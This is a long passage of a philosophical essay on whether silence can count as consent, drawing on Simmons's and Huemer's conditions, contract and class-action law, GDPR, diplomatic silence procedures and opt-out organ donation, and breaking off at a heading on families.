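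Saunders has a point, because a single act of consent doesn't have to reflect approval, as the board member who dislikes the Tuesday meeting shows. Strong evidence that someone agrees isn't consent either. Saunders (2023), in *Opt‐out, mandated choice and informed consent*, imagines a country where donors have to sign up and 99% of people have done so. An irresponsible surgeon removes a dead person's organs without checking the register, because the person almost certainly signed up. If this person was one of the few who hadn't, the surgeon didn't have consent.

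Silence can be an act that gives permission, as when a chairman has just asked for objections. It can also be evidence of what people think, even if no one has asked them anything. Such evidence becomes important when officials claim that a large group has agreed but can't check what each member meant.

An invented example shows how much this evidence can vary. Suppose a government plans to build a road and invites 1,000 people to object by the end of the month. Of these, 600 approve of the road, and 400 oppose it or would if they heard about it. Among the 600 who approve, 570 (95%) stay silent and 30 write in to support the plan.

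If the opponents are well informed and find it easy to object, perhaps only 10% of them, or 40 people, stay silent. Of the 610 people who are then silent, 570 approve, or about 93%. In that case, someone's silence is a good reason to think that they approve.

But suppose most opponents never hear about the road, so that 90% of them, or 360 people, stay silent. Now 570 of the 930 silent people approve, or about 61%. Since 60% of the original 1,000 people approve, knowing that someone stayed silent gives officials almost no further evidence that the person approves.

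The difference depends on how much more likely supporters are than opponents to stay silent. They are 9.5 times as likely in the informed version (95% divided by 10%), but only about 1.06 times as likely in the uninformed version. The odds that a random person approves start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. Multiplying by 9.5 gives odds of 14.25, so a silent person in the informed version has about a 93% probability of approving. Multiplying by 1.06 gives odds of about 1.58, or 61%, in the uninformed version. If both groups were equally likely to stay silent, silence would provide no evidence of approval.

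The uninformed public also looks much happier with the road than the informed public does. Officials receive 40 objections instead of 360, and 93% of people say nothing instead of 61%. Anyone who judged the plan only by counting objections would think it was most popular when silence is the weakest evidence of what people want.

The example also shows a weakness in De Wispelaere's threshold. The uninformed silence passes a 50% test, but only because most people already approved of the road. If 40% had approved and everyone had behaved the same way, about 41% of the silent people would have approved, and their silence would have failed the test. A better test is how far silence changes the probability of approval, which is close to what Bolinger calls the strength of a signal. De Wispelaere's suggestion of comparing procedures could be used this way, by asking whether counting silence does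 better than guessing without it.

Bolinger thinks that when silence is weak evidence of consent and a mistake would mainly harm the silent people, whoever relies on their silence must look for a stronger signal if one is easily available. Officials could, for example, ask some residents directly whether they agreed to the road. The answers would show whether silence indicated approval, but approval from a sample wouldn't be permission from the residents nobody had asked.

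## Must an objection be able to change the outcome?

Suppose Chairman Jones has decided to hold the meeting on Tuesday whatever anyone says, and the whole board knows it. He asks for objections anyway and hears none. Objecting would have been easy and safe, but Jones can learn very little from the members' silence, because a member who hates the idea has hardly more reason to speak than one who likes it.

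Simmons's conditions don't say what an objection must achieve. Huemer (2013), in *The Problem of Political Authority*, supplies a requirement of this kind while arguing that governments have no special right to rule. Before asking whether citizens have implicitly agreed to obey, he sets out four conditions for valid agreements. Put briefly, and with labels added, they are:

1. Opting out: people have a reasonable way of opting out.
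2. Dissent: explicit dissent overrides supposed implicit consent.
3. Effect: an act communicates agreement only if the person believed that, without it, the other side would not have imposed the agreement on him.
4. Mutuality: the obligations in a contract run both ways, and each side's depend on the other's.

Huemer thinks governments fail all of these conditions. People can't opt out without giving up things they have a right to, and the state doesn't recognize explicit rejections of the contract. It imposes the contract on citizens almost regardless of what they do, and it officially renounces any obligations to individuals.

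### The chairman who won't listen

Opting out takes more than objecting. Jones's members can object by raising a hand, which satisfies Simmons's ease condition, but objecting doesn't release them from attending on Tuesday. They could avoid it only by resigning, so Huemer's opt-out condition probably isn't met.

A commenter on the Uehiro Centre's *What social contract?*, a blog post about the book, raises a difficulty for the opting-out condition. Suppose a rich host tells his guests to leave unless they will help clean up, and offers an absurdly large payment to those who stay. Leaving would be unreasonable, but a guest who stays has surely agreed to clean. The post's author replies that opting out has to be reasonable apart from what the deal offers. Walking out of a house is reasonable in that sense, but abandoning home, family and job isn't. Simmons's cost condition needs much the same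 qualification, as the gangrene example showed.

The dissent condition directly protects only the members who speak up. If one member says "I object" and then comes on Tuesday because she has to, Jones can't claim that she agreed by coming.

The effect condition does apply to them. Kevin Corcoran, writing for Econlib in 2025, imagines forcing someone to pay him $100 every month for six cookies. Eating some of the cookies wouldn't show that the victim agreed to the deal, because he would have to pay anyway. Huemer applies the same reasoning to silence. In a passage that a Cato Institute review quotes, he writes that almost everyone knows the state will impose the same laws and taxes on them whether or not they object, so their failure to object can't imply agreement. For the same reason, the board's silence doesn't count as consent.

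Whether silence can count as agreement depends on whether people believe their objections could change the outcome, not on whether they really could. If Jones had kept his decision secret, the members would have thought that an objection could stop him, and their silence could have been agreement. Spoken consent works the same way. A man who asks to borrow a bicycle he would have taken anyway still has permission if the owner says yes. Conversely, if Jones would have given way to a single objection but everyone wrongly thought he wouldn't, their silence would mean little.

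Mutuality seems to belong to contracts rather than to consent in Simmons's strict sense. A woman who lets a friend use her car has given permission even if she gets nothing in return. Jones doesn't owe the board anything for moving the meeting, so his stubbornness doesn't affect this condition. He is limited to what he asked for, so silence about Tuesday doesn't permit a meeting on Monday night.

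### Exempting, blocking and voting

An objection may exempt the objector, so that the proposal goes ahead without him. The party guest who walks out doesn't have to clean, though everyone else still does. Or it may block the proposal for everyone, as when a train window stays shut because one passenger objects to opening it. Or it may count as one vote among others.

A patient who refuses medical treatment both exempts himself from it and blocks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry notes that a single patient with no expertise can veto some treatments even against the will of many other people. Few people find this troubling, because the refusal stops only the patient's own treatment.

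Voting procedures can also give silence a meaning. The Appellate Court of Illinois (1990) described an earlier case in which three village trustees voted for two ordinances, one voted against, and another didn't vote because a lawyer had told him his vote wasn't necessary. The state's supreme court counted him as agreeing with the majority and upheld the ordinances. Some condominium associations go further with "deemed consent" clauses. The law firm Fox Rothschild says these let a board announce a deadline for objecting to a rule change and count every owner who doesn't object in time as a vote in favor.

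Whether a single vote satisfies the effect condition depends on the size of the group. Suppose a proposal fails if most of an 11-member board objects, and ten of the members are each as likely to object as not. The eleventh member's objection then changes the outcome only if exactly five of the ten object, which has a probability of about 25%. With 1,000 other members instead of ten, the probability of an even split is about 2.5%. If each of the 1,000 has only a 40% chance of objecting, the probability falls to about 1 in 29 billion.

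Read strictly, Huemer's wording excludes all these cases, because no member can be confident that his objection would stop the proposal. This requirement seems too strict for the small board, where anyone who cared would have good reason to speak, but about right for the last case, where an opponent might object on principle but could hardly expect to achieve anything.

A vote also doesn't automatically bind the people who lose it. In an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Huemer imagines a group of friends in which five want to rob you and three are against it. The majority doesn't make the robbery permissible. A board can bind its outvoted members because they joined under rules that allow it, and a condominium owner may have accepted similar rules when she bought her apartment. If people never accepted such rules, others can't give permission on their behalf by voting or staying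 silent.

### A risk that falls on everyone or no one

Suppose a company wants to build a dam above a valley, and if the dam broke, the water would reach every house. The company can't exempt a resident who objects from the risk, because it can't keep a flood away from one house. She could move away, but she would be giving up her home to escape someone else's project. So the company can either let her block the dam or count her objection along with everyone else's. The worst catastrophes people fear from frontier AI would be similar, except that objectors would have nowhere to move.

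Giving everyone a veto soon becomes unworkable. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that a rule of actual consent would let you veto anyone else's driving in your town and let your neighbor veto your heating your house with coal. People would all block one another, creating what he calls "a society of stalemates". This could happen even if objectors were rare. If each of 10,000 residents independently had a 99.9% chance of accepting the dam, the chance that nobody objected would be about 1 in 22,000.

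A veto can also leave other people in danger. If the valley floods every spring and the dam would prevent that, a resident who blocks the dam leaves her neighbors exposed to the floods. Hansson argues more generally that actual consent isn't much help in choosing when every option carries some risk and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks others want to impose.

But if nobody can block the dam, an individual's silence doesn't authorize anything. A resident who knows that the company will build it regardless is in the same position as Jones's board. The company therefore can't dismiss vetoes as impractical and then treat her silence as a decision not to use one. A vote that could change the plan would give her silence some meaning, but the neighbors who objected still wouldn't have consented.

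### Replies to the veto problem

One reply is that people have no right against very small risks, so nobody needs their permission to impose them. But the threshold is hard to set. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Hansson quotes, observed that a tradition on which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights has no minimum harm, and so can't easily justify a minimum probability. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers this reply and another, that people may impose some risks if they compensate anyone whose rights they infringe. It finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the threat of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies and why.

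Endörfer, writing in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, is more hopeful about compensation. He thinks that prohibiting highly beneficial activities outright is often indefensible, and that requiring compensation for the harm they cause is likely to be an important part of a compromise. This is plausible for crashes and pollution, but compensation helps much less if the harm would kill the people meant to receive it or ruin whoever was meant to pay it.

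In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that a principle for risk must respect the rights of people who impose risks as well as the rights of people exposed to them. On this view, the driver has some claim to get to work even though the pedestrian has a claim to safety.

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when other considerations override it. Comparing total risks with total benefits is not enough to settle this. He imagines a gas leak in a factory, where the only competent repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if he went in. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman in would result in fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 10), but a rational person could still refuse to send him, out of fairness to him.

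Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since a stranger's driving endangers her without benefiting her. Hansson therefore allows exchanges of risk. Others may drive near her if she may drive near them, and she may have to live near a factory whose products she never buys if other people live near the factories that supply her. But a society could satisfy this rule while giving one class safe jobs and another class dangerous ones, as long as the class with dangerous jobs was slightly better off than it would be outside society. So he finally proposes that people may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to their advantage.

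This seems a better way to think about traffic than asking every pedestrian for permission. But it replaces consent and gives no reason to count silence as consent. To defend the dam on this basis, the company would have to show each resident that the arrangement is fair and benefits her, and her silence would prove neither. The rule is also harder to apply to a danger that could kill everyone, since exchanging small risks works partly because most people survive to enjoy the benefits.

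Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, recommends a more extensive consent procedure for technology than for medicine, but one that gives each individual less decisive authority. Patients seldom question whether curing disease is worthwhile, but people often doubt that they need a new technology. Opponents of 3G phone antennas, for example, complained that the antennas served no purpose except luxury. Asveld therefore thinks the procedure should cover the choices that come before a technology is developed, as well as its risks.

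Her proposal would make objecting more worthwhile and avoid stalemate. But people who can influence a decision without being able to refuse don't give permission in Simmons's sense. A share in the decision may well be the most anyone can offer them when a risk affects millions of people.

### Is the effect condition a sixth condition?

The requirement that consent be voluntary doesn't seem to cover the effect condition. Lecture notes from Pomona College compare a mugger's victim, who isn't bound by his promise to hand over his money, with a defeated army, whose surrender seems binding even though the alternative was destruction. Whatever explains the difference, both the victim and the army can change what happens to them by agreeing, but refusing would be terrible for them. Jones's board members can refuse without suffering for it, and their silence is entirely voluntary, but they have no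 control over the meeting.

A reader of the Uehiro Centre post suggests that nobody can consent unless they could end up with no contract at all, but this is too strong as a rule for every kind of consent. Suppose a patient knows that his arrogant surgeon will operate whatever he says, and he sincerely tells her he wants the operation. He seems to have consented. If he had said nothing, she couldn't have told whether he was willing or had given up arguing. The effect condition is therefore mainly about silence, and Simmons's exception for people who later confirm what they meant should apply to this condition too.

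The awareness condition comes closer to covering this case, because it requires that the situation clearly call for consent. When everyone knows that Jones will go ahead anyway, "Any objections?" is only a polite way to end an announcement. Simmons could therefore say that his list already excludes the case. The effect condition is still worth listing separately, because a request for permission and a request for comments can look identical, with the same form and deadline.

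The condition is also a matter of degree. Suppose the well-informed opponents of the road in the earlier example thought the government would build it anyway, so perhaps 70% of them stayed silent instead of 10%. Only about 67% of the silent people would then approve of the road, instead of 93%, even though everyone knew about it and could easily have objected.

The dam company would therefore have to give objections some real power before it could treat anyone's silence as permission. For example, it could promise to abandon the plan if a third of the valley's residents objected. A resident who knew this and stayed quiet might well have accepted the dam, but her silence wouldn't count as consent from a neighbor who objected.

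## When do law and diplomacy treat silence as agreement?

Philosophers can leave borderline cases open, but courts and international organizations have to decide whether someone who said nothing has, for example, sold a horse or given up a lawsuit. Many of them have written rules for deciding. Several of these rules reverse the maxim that silence gives consent, so that silence does not count as consent unless an exception applies.

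### Contracts

In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1863), a standard case in English contract law, an uncle thought he had bought his nephew's horse for £30, while the nephew thought he had sold it for 30 guineas (£31 10s). On January 2, 1861, the uncle wrote offering to split the difference and said that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his at £30 15s. The nephew didn't reply. Nearly eight weeks later, he auctioned his farming stock and told the auctioneer that the horse was already sold. The auctioneer sold it anyway, and the uncle sued him.

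The uncle lost. Judge Willes held that he had no right to impose a sale on his nephew just because the nephew had not written back to refuse. Willes accepted that the nephew meant his uncle to have the horse at that price, but this intention was not enough for consent because the nephew had not told his uncle about it or done anything to bind himself.

The letter set no deadline, so the nephew's silence fails Simmons's period and cut-off conditions. But Willes didn't rely on that, and a deadline probably wouldn't have turned the silence into consent. The uncle had no standing to demand an answer, so he was more like Furner's street vendor than Chairman Jones. Without a standing requirement, people would have to keep refusing offers they had never asked for. Simmons doesn't list this requirement separately, though it may be part of what he means by a situation that clearly calls for consent.

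The same general rule applies to much international trade. Under the United Nations sales convention, silence or inactivity is not in itself acceptance (UNILEX, *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*).

American law has some exceptions. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reprints section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. Under this section, a person's silence can count as acceptance of an offer if they take the benefit of services after a reasonable chance to reject them, and have reason to know that the provider expects payment. *Exceptions* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) gives the example of a carpenter who notices a collapsing porch and offers to fix it. If the owner says nothing and lets him do the work, the owner has to pay.

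Silence can also count as acceptance if past dealings make it reasonable to expect the recipient to refuse an offer they don't want. In a Massachusetts case of 1893, a whip maker had accepted and paid for several shipments of eelskins. It then received another shipment, kept it for months without saying anything, and had to pay for it too. Both the owner and the whip maker had a reason to speak up that didn't depend on the other side announcing that silence would count as agreement.

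The last exception covers offers that do say silence will count as acceptance, but only if the silent person intends to accept. Williston, in *Sec 91a Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, part of a treatise on contracts, explains that silence can have many causes and remains ambiguous even when the offer states how the sender will interpret it. Under this rule, Felthouse's nephew would apparently have sold his horse. The rule is unusual because only the silent person knows for certain whether there is a contract. Still, it seems fair, since the person who chose to rely on silence bears the risk of misreading it. It also fits Simmons's view that people can't consent unintentionally.

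### Lawsuits people join by doing nothing

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. In American class actions for money, people usually belong to the class unless they ask to leave, and the judgment settles the claims of those who stay, whether the class wins or loses.

In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985), the US Supreme Court decided what has to happen before a class action can bind people who stay silent. Phillips had delayed royalty payments to 33,000 owners of gas rights, whose claims for interest averaged $100 each. Each owner was sent a letter with a form for leaving the case. About 3,400 returned the form, and the Kansas court also left out 1,500 whose letters never reached them. Phillips wanted to be sure that nobody could sue it again. It argued that the Kansas court couldn't bind the remaining 28,100, most of whom had no connection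 to Kansas, because failing to return a form isn't consent.

The Court held that silence was enough if members received the best notice practicable, describing the case and their rights in it, and could take part in person or through a lawyer. They also needed a form for opting out, and the people suing on their behalf had to represent them adequately throughout. The Court noted that members risked little by staying in, since they didn't have to travel or hire a lawyer and would rarely owe anything if the case failed. It limited its ruling to claims wholly or mainly for money.

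*Do Mandatory Monetary Settlement Classes Violate Due Process?* interprets the decision as holding that members who didn't opt out had effectively consented to the Kansas court's jurisdiction. The opinion partly supports this, because it describes the main question as how strict the requirement for showing consent should be. It also cites the 3,400 opt-outs as evidence against the charge that the procedure bound people through inertia. The opt-outs show that about 10% of the owners understood the letter and could use the form, but they are weak evidence about everyone else.

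One of the Court's other reasons counts against treating the silence as consent. The Court worried that making people opt in would shut out small claimants, and it quoted a drafter of the federal rules who thought ignorance, timidity or unfamiliarity with the law would keep them from signing up. The same things could keep people from opting out, so it's hard to see why their silence should show that they want to be in the lawsuit. A better argument for the procedure is that most members gain from a case they could never afford to bring alone, but that concerns their interests and not whether they agreed.

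A recent settlement shows how the procedure works on a larger scale. Three authors sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading pirated books, on behalf of a class of copyright owners that also included publishers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the administrator sent notices to 594,945 possible members of the class. Notices to 506,194 of them, who were linked to 99.5% of the works, didn't come back. By the opt-out deadline of February 9, 2026, members had submitted 350 valid requests, covering 1,802 works. The settlement's website, *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, warned that if none of a work's owners did anything, they would get no money and lose the right to sue over the same claims.

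By April 16, claims covered 91.3% of the works. Subtracting those and the opt-outs leaves about 40,000 works, or 8%, whose owners had apparently neither filed a claim nor opted out. The settlement binds these owners on the basis of their silence alone.

The court's treatment of late requests closely matches Simmons's conditions. The administrator mailed an entertainment lawyer a notice in December, but he tried to opt out more than four months after a clear deadline, and the court refused. It made exceptions for two co-authors, an aunt and her nephew, who didn't know there was anything to answer until the deadline had passed. The nephew had never received the notice and was one week late. The aunt, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline, couldn't understand the notice, and then had a stroke.

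However, the two co-authors had to come forward to get their exceptions. The court relied on official guidance under which notice is reasonable if it reaches 70–95% of a class, so a settlement can bind many people who never hear of it and who clearly fail the awareness condition. The Kansas court had excluded owners whose letters didn't reach them, but the class in the Anthropic case had no such exclusion.

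### Two fields that require a yes

In 2013 the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery. Its entry page had an already ticked box for agreeing to let the company track the entrant's browsing for advertising. People could untick the box and still enter. A German appeals court accepted this because users would realize they could untick it. The EU Court of Justice disagreed in *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019), holding that nobody could tell in practice whether a user who left the tick in place had agreed, since they might not have read the text or even noticed the box.

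The explanatory preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, says: "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent" (Recital 32). The regulation's definition of consent requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. EU cookie rules gave users only a right to refuse until a 2009 directive required websites to get their consent.

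Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. A company that lacks consent may be able to rely on another ground without claiming that anyone agreed.

Rules on sexual consent have moved in the same direction. A 2014 California law requires colleges that receive state money for student aid to use an affirmative-consent standard in their sexual assault policies. Under this standard, neither silence nor a lack of resistance is consent, and agreement has to continue throughout the sexual activity. Sweden changed its criminal law in 2018 so that sex with someone who isn't taking part voluntarily can be rape even without violence or threats.

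One reason for these rules is that some people freeze during an assault and can't speak or move, so they can't easily object. Others keep quiet because they fear what will happen if they refuse, which is the problem the cost condition addresses. The other person often can't tell either kind of silence from willingness. The silent person may also never have been asked, and there is no announced period for objections.

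Critics object that willing partners often say nothing, so a strict rule could treat wanted sex as misconduct. They also worry that accused students will have to prove their partner agreed. Supporters reply that people can express agreement through actions as well as words. The critics are right that a silent person may be willing, but the rule concerns whether the other person may treat silence as agreement. Asking is easy, and wrongly assuming agreement seriously harms the person who said nothing.

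### Agreements between states

Governments can usually object more easily than individuals because they employ diplomats and lawyers to read proposals. International bodies therefore often treat a government's silence as agreement.

Under a silence procedure, states adopt a text unless one of them objects before a deadline. In the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the chair proposes the procedure at a meeting and announces exactly when the silence period will end. Any state can block the procedure at that meeting. If none does, officials circulate the text, and a single written objection or amendment before the deadline defeats the decision for everyone. The chair then tells all the states whether the decision passed.

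This procedure is very close to Jones's board meeting. It meets all five of Simmons's conditions and the effect condition, since each state knows that its objection would block the text. Diplomats often use it as a last step after negotiating the substance, or for routine business. The Council of the European Union's 2006 rules, for example, allowed it for appointing members of advisory committees. A state in a small minority may still stay quiet to avoid looking obstructive, but Simmons would probably consider that too weak a reason to keep its silence from counting as consent.

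Silence can also bind states to rules with larger consequences. The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries prepare for and respond to disease outbreaks. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed on amendments to them on June 1, 2024, and the director-general formally notified states on September 19. According to a ministerial answer to the UK Parliament, the UK then had ten months to review the amendments and to reject or enter reservations to any of them. The deadline was July 19, 2025, and the amendments took effect two months later for states, like the UK, that had neither rejected them nor entered reservations. The United States rejected them the day before the deadline, as Reuters reported in *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025).

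The South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, contrasts the health amendments, which applied to governments unless they opted out, with the WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, which governments have to ratify to join. The silent governments had at least agreed to the opt-out procedure, which is in the WHO constitution they accepted when they joined. They resemble Edward's board member who signs a contract under which silence will bind him. Their citizens are in a different position because the WHO notified governments, and only governments could reject the amendments.

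Customary international law is harder to fit to Simmons's conditions. It consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (International Law Commission, 2018) concludes that failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence of acceptance as law, but only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. These requirements are roughly the same as Simmons's awareness and ease conditions.

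A state that wants to stay outside a new rule must clearly tell other states of its objection while the rule is still forming, and must then maintain that objection. Some states did this when others began to accept that a country's territorial waters could extend 12 miles from its coast. Objecting after the rule has formed is too late, but nobody sets a deadline, and a state may have no way of knowing in advance exactly when the rule will form.

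On Simmons's account, silence would not count as consent if nobody had announced the deadline for objecting. The Commission avoids this problem because it doesn't claim that silent states consented. It explains in a note to its conclusions that acceptance as law refers to "legal conviction and not to formal consent". States' silence is therefore evidence of what they believe the law to be.

### How the rules compare

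The table compares each kind of silence with Simmons's conditions.

| Kind of silence | Does it bind? | Awareness | Period | Cut-off | Ease | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the uncle's letter | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Section 69 exceptions | Yes | Usually | Loosely | Loosely | Yes | Yes |
| Not opting out of a class action | Yes | Not assured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving a box ticked | No | Not assured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
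| Silence toward a sexual partner | No | Often not | No | No | Often not | Often not |
| Silence procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not rejecting the health amendments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not reacting to an emerging custom | As evidence | Usually | No | No | Usually | Varies |

Staying in a class action and leaving a box ticked have the same entries, but only the first binds people. This is probably because explicit consent is harder to get in a class action. Planet49 could have got a clear answer from every entrant by leaving the box empty, whereas a lawsuit over $100 claims might collapse if every member had to sign up. This fits Bolinger's view that people should look for a stronger signal when one is easily available. The silent class members also stood to gain from the lawsuit, while the tracking mainly benefited Planet49 and its advertising partners.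 The stakes don't explain the difference, because a copyright claim worth $3,000 matters more to most people than a cookie.

When silence binds, someone has usually told the silent people directly, by letter, at a meeting or through an official notification. The porch owner didn't need a letter because he could see the carpenter working. People tend to get more time to object when there is more to decide. The chair of a silence procedure can set a short period for an urgent text, while the court in the Anthropic case works from a 35-day standard for class members, and governments had ten months to study the health amendments.

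These cases mostly involve money or the wording of official texts. The health amendments are more serious, but they bound governments that had accepted the procedure and had staff to review each change. Under opt-out organ donation, silence counts as consent to the use of a person's organs, but only after death. No case in the table allows someone to put another person's life at risk because that person stayed silent.

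### Binding people who haven't consented

A rule that treats silence as binding can be justified even if the people it binds never consented. For example, someone who waits too long to sue loses the claim, even if he never agreed to lose it. The deadline is justified because it helps courts settle disputes while the evidence is fresh and ensures that the other side knows when it can no longer be sued.

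For similar reasons, states can lose territory by staying silent for a long time. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia had lost an island in the Savannah River to South Carolina, although a treaty of 1787 had given Georgia all the islands in the river. South Carolina had joined the island to its own shore with dredged sand and taxed it for decades, and Georgia had known about this without objecting. Lawyers call this acquiescence. Georgia was more like the tenant who puts up with his neighbor's drumming than the board members who answer Jones's question, but unlike the tenant, it lost its right to complain.

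Some American class actions don't let members leave. Cottreau, writing in the New York University Law Review, notes that these cases can extinguish people's claims without their consent, and argues that many are unfair enough to call for a strong right to opt out, so that people with a lot at stake can pursue their own cases instead of depending on lawyers whose interests may differ from theirs. Without that right, members' silence can't justify the result, because they had no way to refuse. Binding them has to be justified by how well others represented them and whether the outcome was fair.

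## What has opt-out organ donation shown about the silence of a whole population?

Opt-out systems for organ donation, which British law calls "deemed consent", let doctors take organs from people who died without registering an objection. Most countries exclude some groups, such as children, adults who lack mental capacity, and people who have recently moved there. Relatives have no say in a "hard" system, such as Austria's, but in a "soft" one doctors consult them and seldom go ahead if they object.

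Opt-out donation laws are probably the closest thing to a large-scale test of silence as consent. They cover nearly every adult in a country, including people who never follow the news, whereas a class action covers people who share one kind of claim, and a silence procedure covers a few dozen governments with diplomats who read what they are sent. Officials also count the refusals, and researchers have studied what the public knew and what families decided.

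### How Wales, England and the Netherlands gave notice

Wales passed its opt-out law in 2013 and brought it into force in 2015. People could register a refusal from April of that year, eight months before the law took effect. England followed on May 20, 2020. According to *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation* (Jansen, Williment and colleagues, 2022), English officials had learned from Wales that the public needed at least a year of publicity. They had £11.7 million for marketing and used television, radio, social media and billboards. They kept the advertising light for nine months and planned to increase it in the last three, but the pandemic arrived during those months.

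English adults can refuse at any time and change their minds later, so most have had years to respond, whereas Anna and Lena had one night. Everyone knows that the period for refusing ends at death, which satisfies Simmons's cut-off condition, but in an odd way, since hardly anyone knows when they will die.

Refusing is fairly easy for people who use the internet. But *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can register a refusal only through a website or the health service's app, whereas about 89% of those who sign up as donors do so while applying for or renewing a driving license. Officials therefore offer people the chance to sign up, but people who want to refuse have to look for a way to do it. Some health service staff who commented on the change in *I am in favour of organ donation* worried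 that homeless, elderly and vulnerable people would find it hard to refuse.

After the Dutch opt-out law took effect on July 1, 2020, the government spent a year writing to all 7 million adults who weren't yet on the donor register. They could answer yes or no, or leave the decision to their relatives or a named person. Anyone who didn't answer received a second letter, and then a third confirming that the register now listed them as having "no objection", which legally counts the same as a yes. They could still change this online at any hour. The letters cost €24 million, about €3.40 per person, and the government spent another €15 million on media campaigns. It also prepared material for prisoners, homeless people, deaf people and people who read poorly.

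By the end of July 2021, 3.3 million people had not replied. Refusals had risen from 2.3 million to 4.3 million, and agreements from 3.8 million to 4.8 million. So when the government pressed people who had been silent for years, about twice as many refused as agreed. This doesn't show that most of the remaining 3.3 million were opposed, because people who wanted to refuse had more reason to reply, since silence would give them the opposite of what they wanted.

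In January 2026, 31% of the Dutch had registered a refusal, compared with 4% of people in England. Attitudes may explain part of this gap, since the Dutch bill passed the lower house by a single vote, while the English one had so much support that it never needed a vote. But Dutch refusals nearly doubled once the letters went out, which suggests that many English people would also refuse if someone asked them. England's 4% resembles the low number of objections to the road in the earlier example, where most opponents hadn't heard of the plan.

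News can also prompt refusals. Opt-outs in England peaked at 295,000 in a single month, about five months before the law took effect, when false stories about it were spreading on social media. In the month the law took effect, 144,000 people opted out. Many people could evidently find the opt-out form once something had alarmed them.

### How many people knew what their silence meant?

The largest set of surveys on the English law ran from 2018 to 2022 and had 45,439 respondents. *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* (Boadu, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that an average of 58% knew about the change, compared with 31% among people from minority ethnic groups. The respondents belonged to an online panel and answered in English, so the surveys probably missed many of the people hardest to inform.

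The average includes surveys from before the main campaign. By about autumn 2021, awareness of the change in the law was around 70%. The people whose knowledge matters most are those who stayed silent, and they probably knew less than average. About 46% of English adults were then on the register, as donors or refusers. If all of them knew, then only 24 of the remaining 54 in every 100 adults knew, or about 44%. If registered people were no better informed than everyone else, the figure for silent adults would be 70%. So between 30% and 56% of silent adults probably didn't know that the law had changed.

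People can also know that a law has changed without knowing what their silence now means. The official evaluation of the English law combined surveys, hospital data and interviews with the public, hospital staff and bereaved families. McLaughlin and Mays (2024) summarize it in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* and conclude that the campaigns were ineffective and that the public still doesn't understand deemed consent.

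In Wales, 83% of people knew about the change to opt-out donation in June 2016, according to a reader's response to McCartney's *When organ donation isn't a donation*, but this figure includes people who remembered the change only when an interviewer mentioned it. In the Netherlands, 85% of the population knew about the new law after the letters and campaigns. But about a third of the people interviewed for *Information Needs of People With Limited Health Literacy* had never heard of it, and most of the others didn't know what they had to do. This small interview study can't show how common such ignorance is, but it shows that the letters failed to reach some people with limited health literacy. Some interviewees said it was unfair that people who don't understand the letter automatically become donors.

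Awareness doesn't necessarily grow as a law gets older. *Presumed post-mortem donors* reports that about 60% of the Portuguese university students surveyed didn't know that their country treats everyone who hasn't objected as a potential donor. Beraldo and Karpus cite a 2019 review finding that people in opt-out countries tend to know less about their own system than people in opt-in countries. This is perhaps because people in opt-in countries learn about the system by signing up, while an opt-out system can operate for decades without most people having to do anything.

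### Why registration figures don't measure agreement

Much of the enthusiasm for opt-out laws comes from research on default effects, people's tendency to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein made the effect famous in 2003 with a short article in *Science*, "Do Defaults Save Lives?", which found that far more people counted as donors in opt-out countries than in opt-in ones. The usual illustration is Austria and Germany, neighbors with similar cultures and a common language. Williams, O'Donovan and Wilkinson (2022), in *Presumed dissent?*, give the registration rates as 99% in opt-out Austria and 12% in opt-in Germany.

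The German figure counts people who said yes, while the Austrian one counts everyone who didn't say no, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in how many people agree to donate. The English register can produce a similar gap without anyone changing their mind about donation. In January 2026, 40% of residents had said yes, 4% had said no, and 56% had said nothing. By the German method, 40% of people in England are donors, and by the Austrian method, 96% are.

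*Does changing defaults save lives* (2020), a review of experiments and of comparisons between countries and over time, found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out policies, but called the default one factor among many. Countries differ in their road deaths, health spending and transplant services, and governments that change the default often put more money into transplants at the same time. Even a clear rise in transplants would show only that the policy worked, not that the people who stayed silent had agreed.

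### What families make of silence

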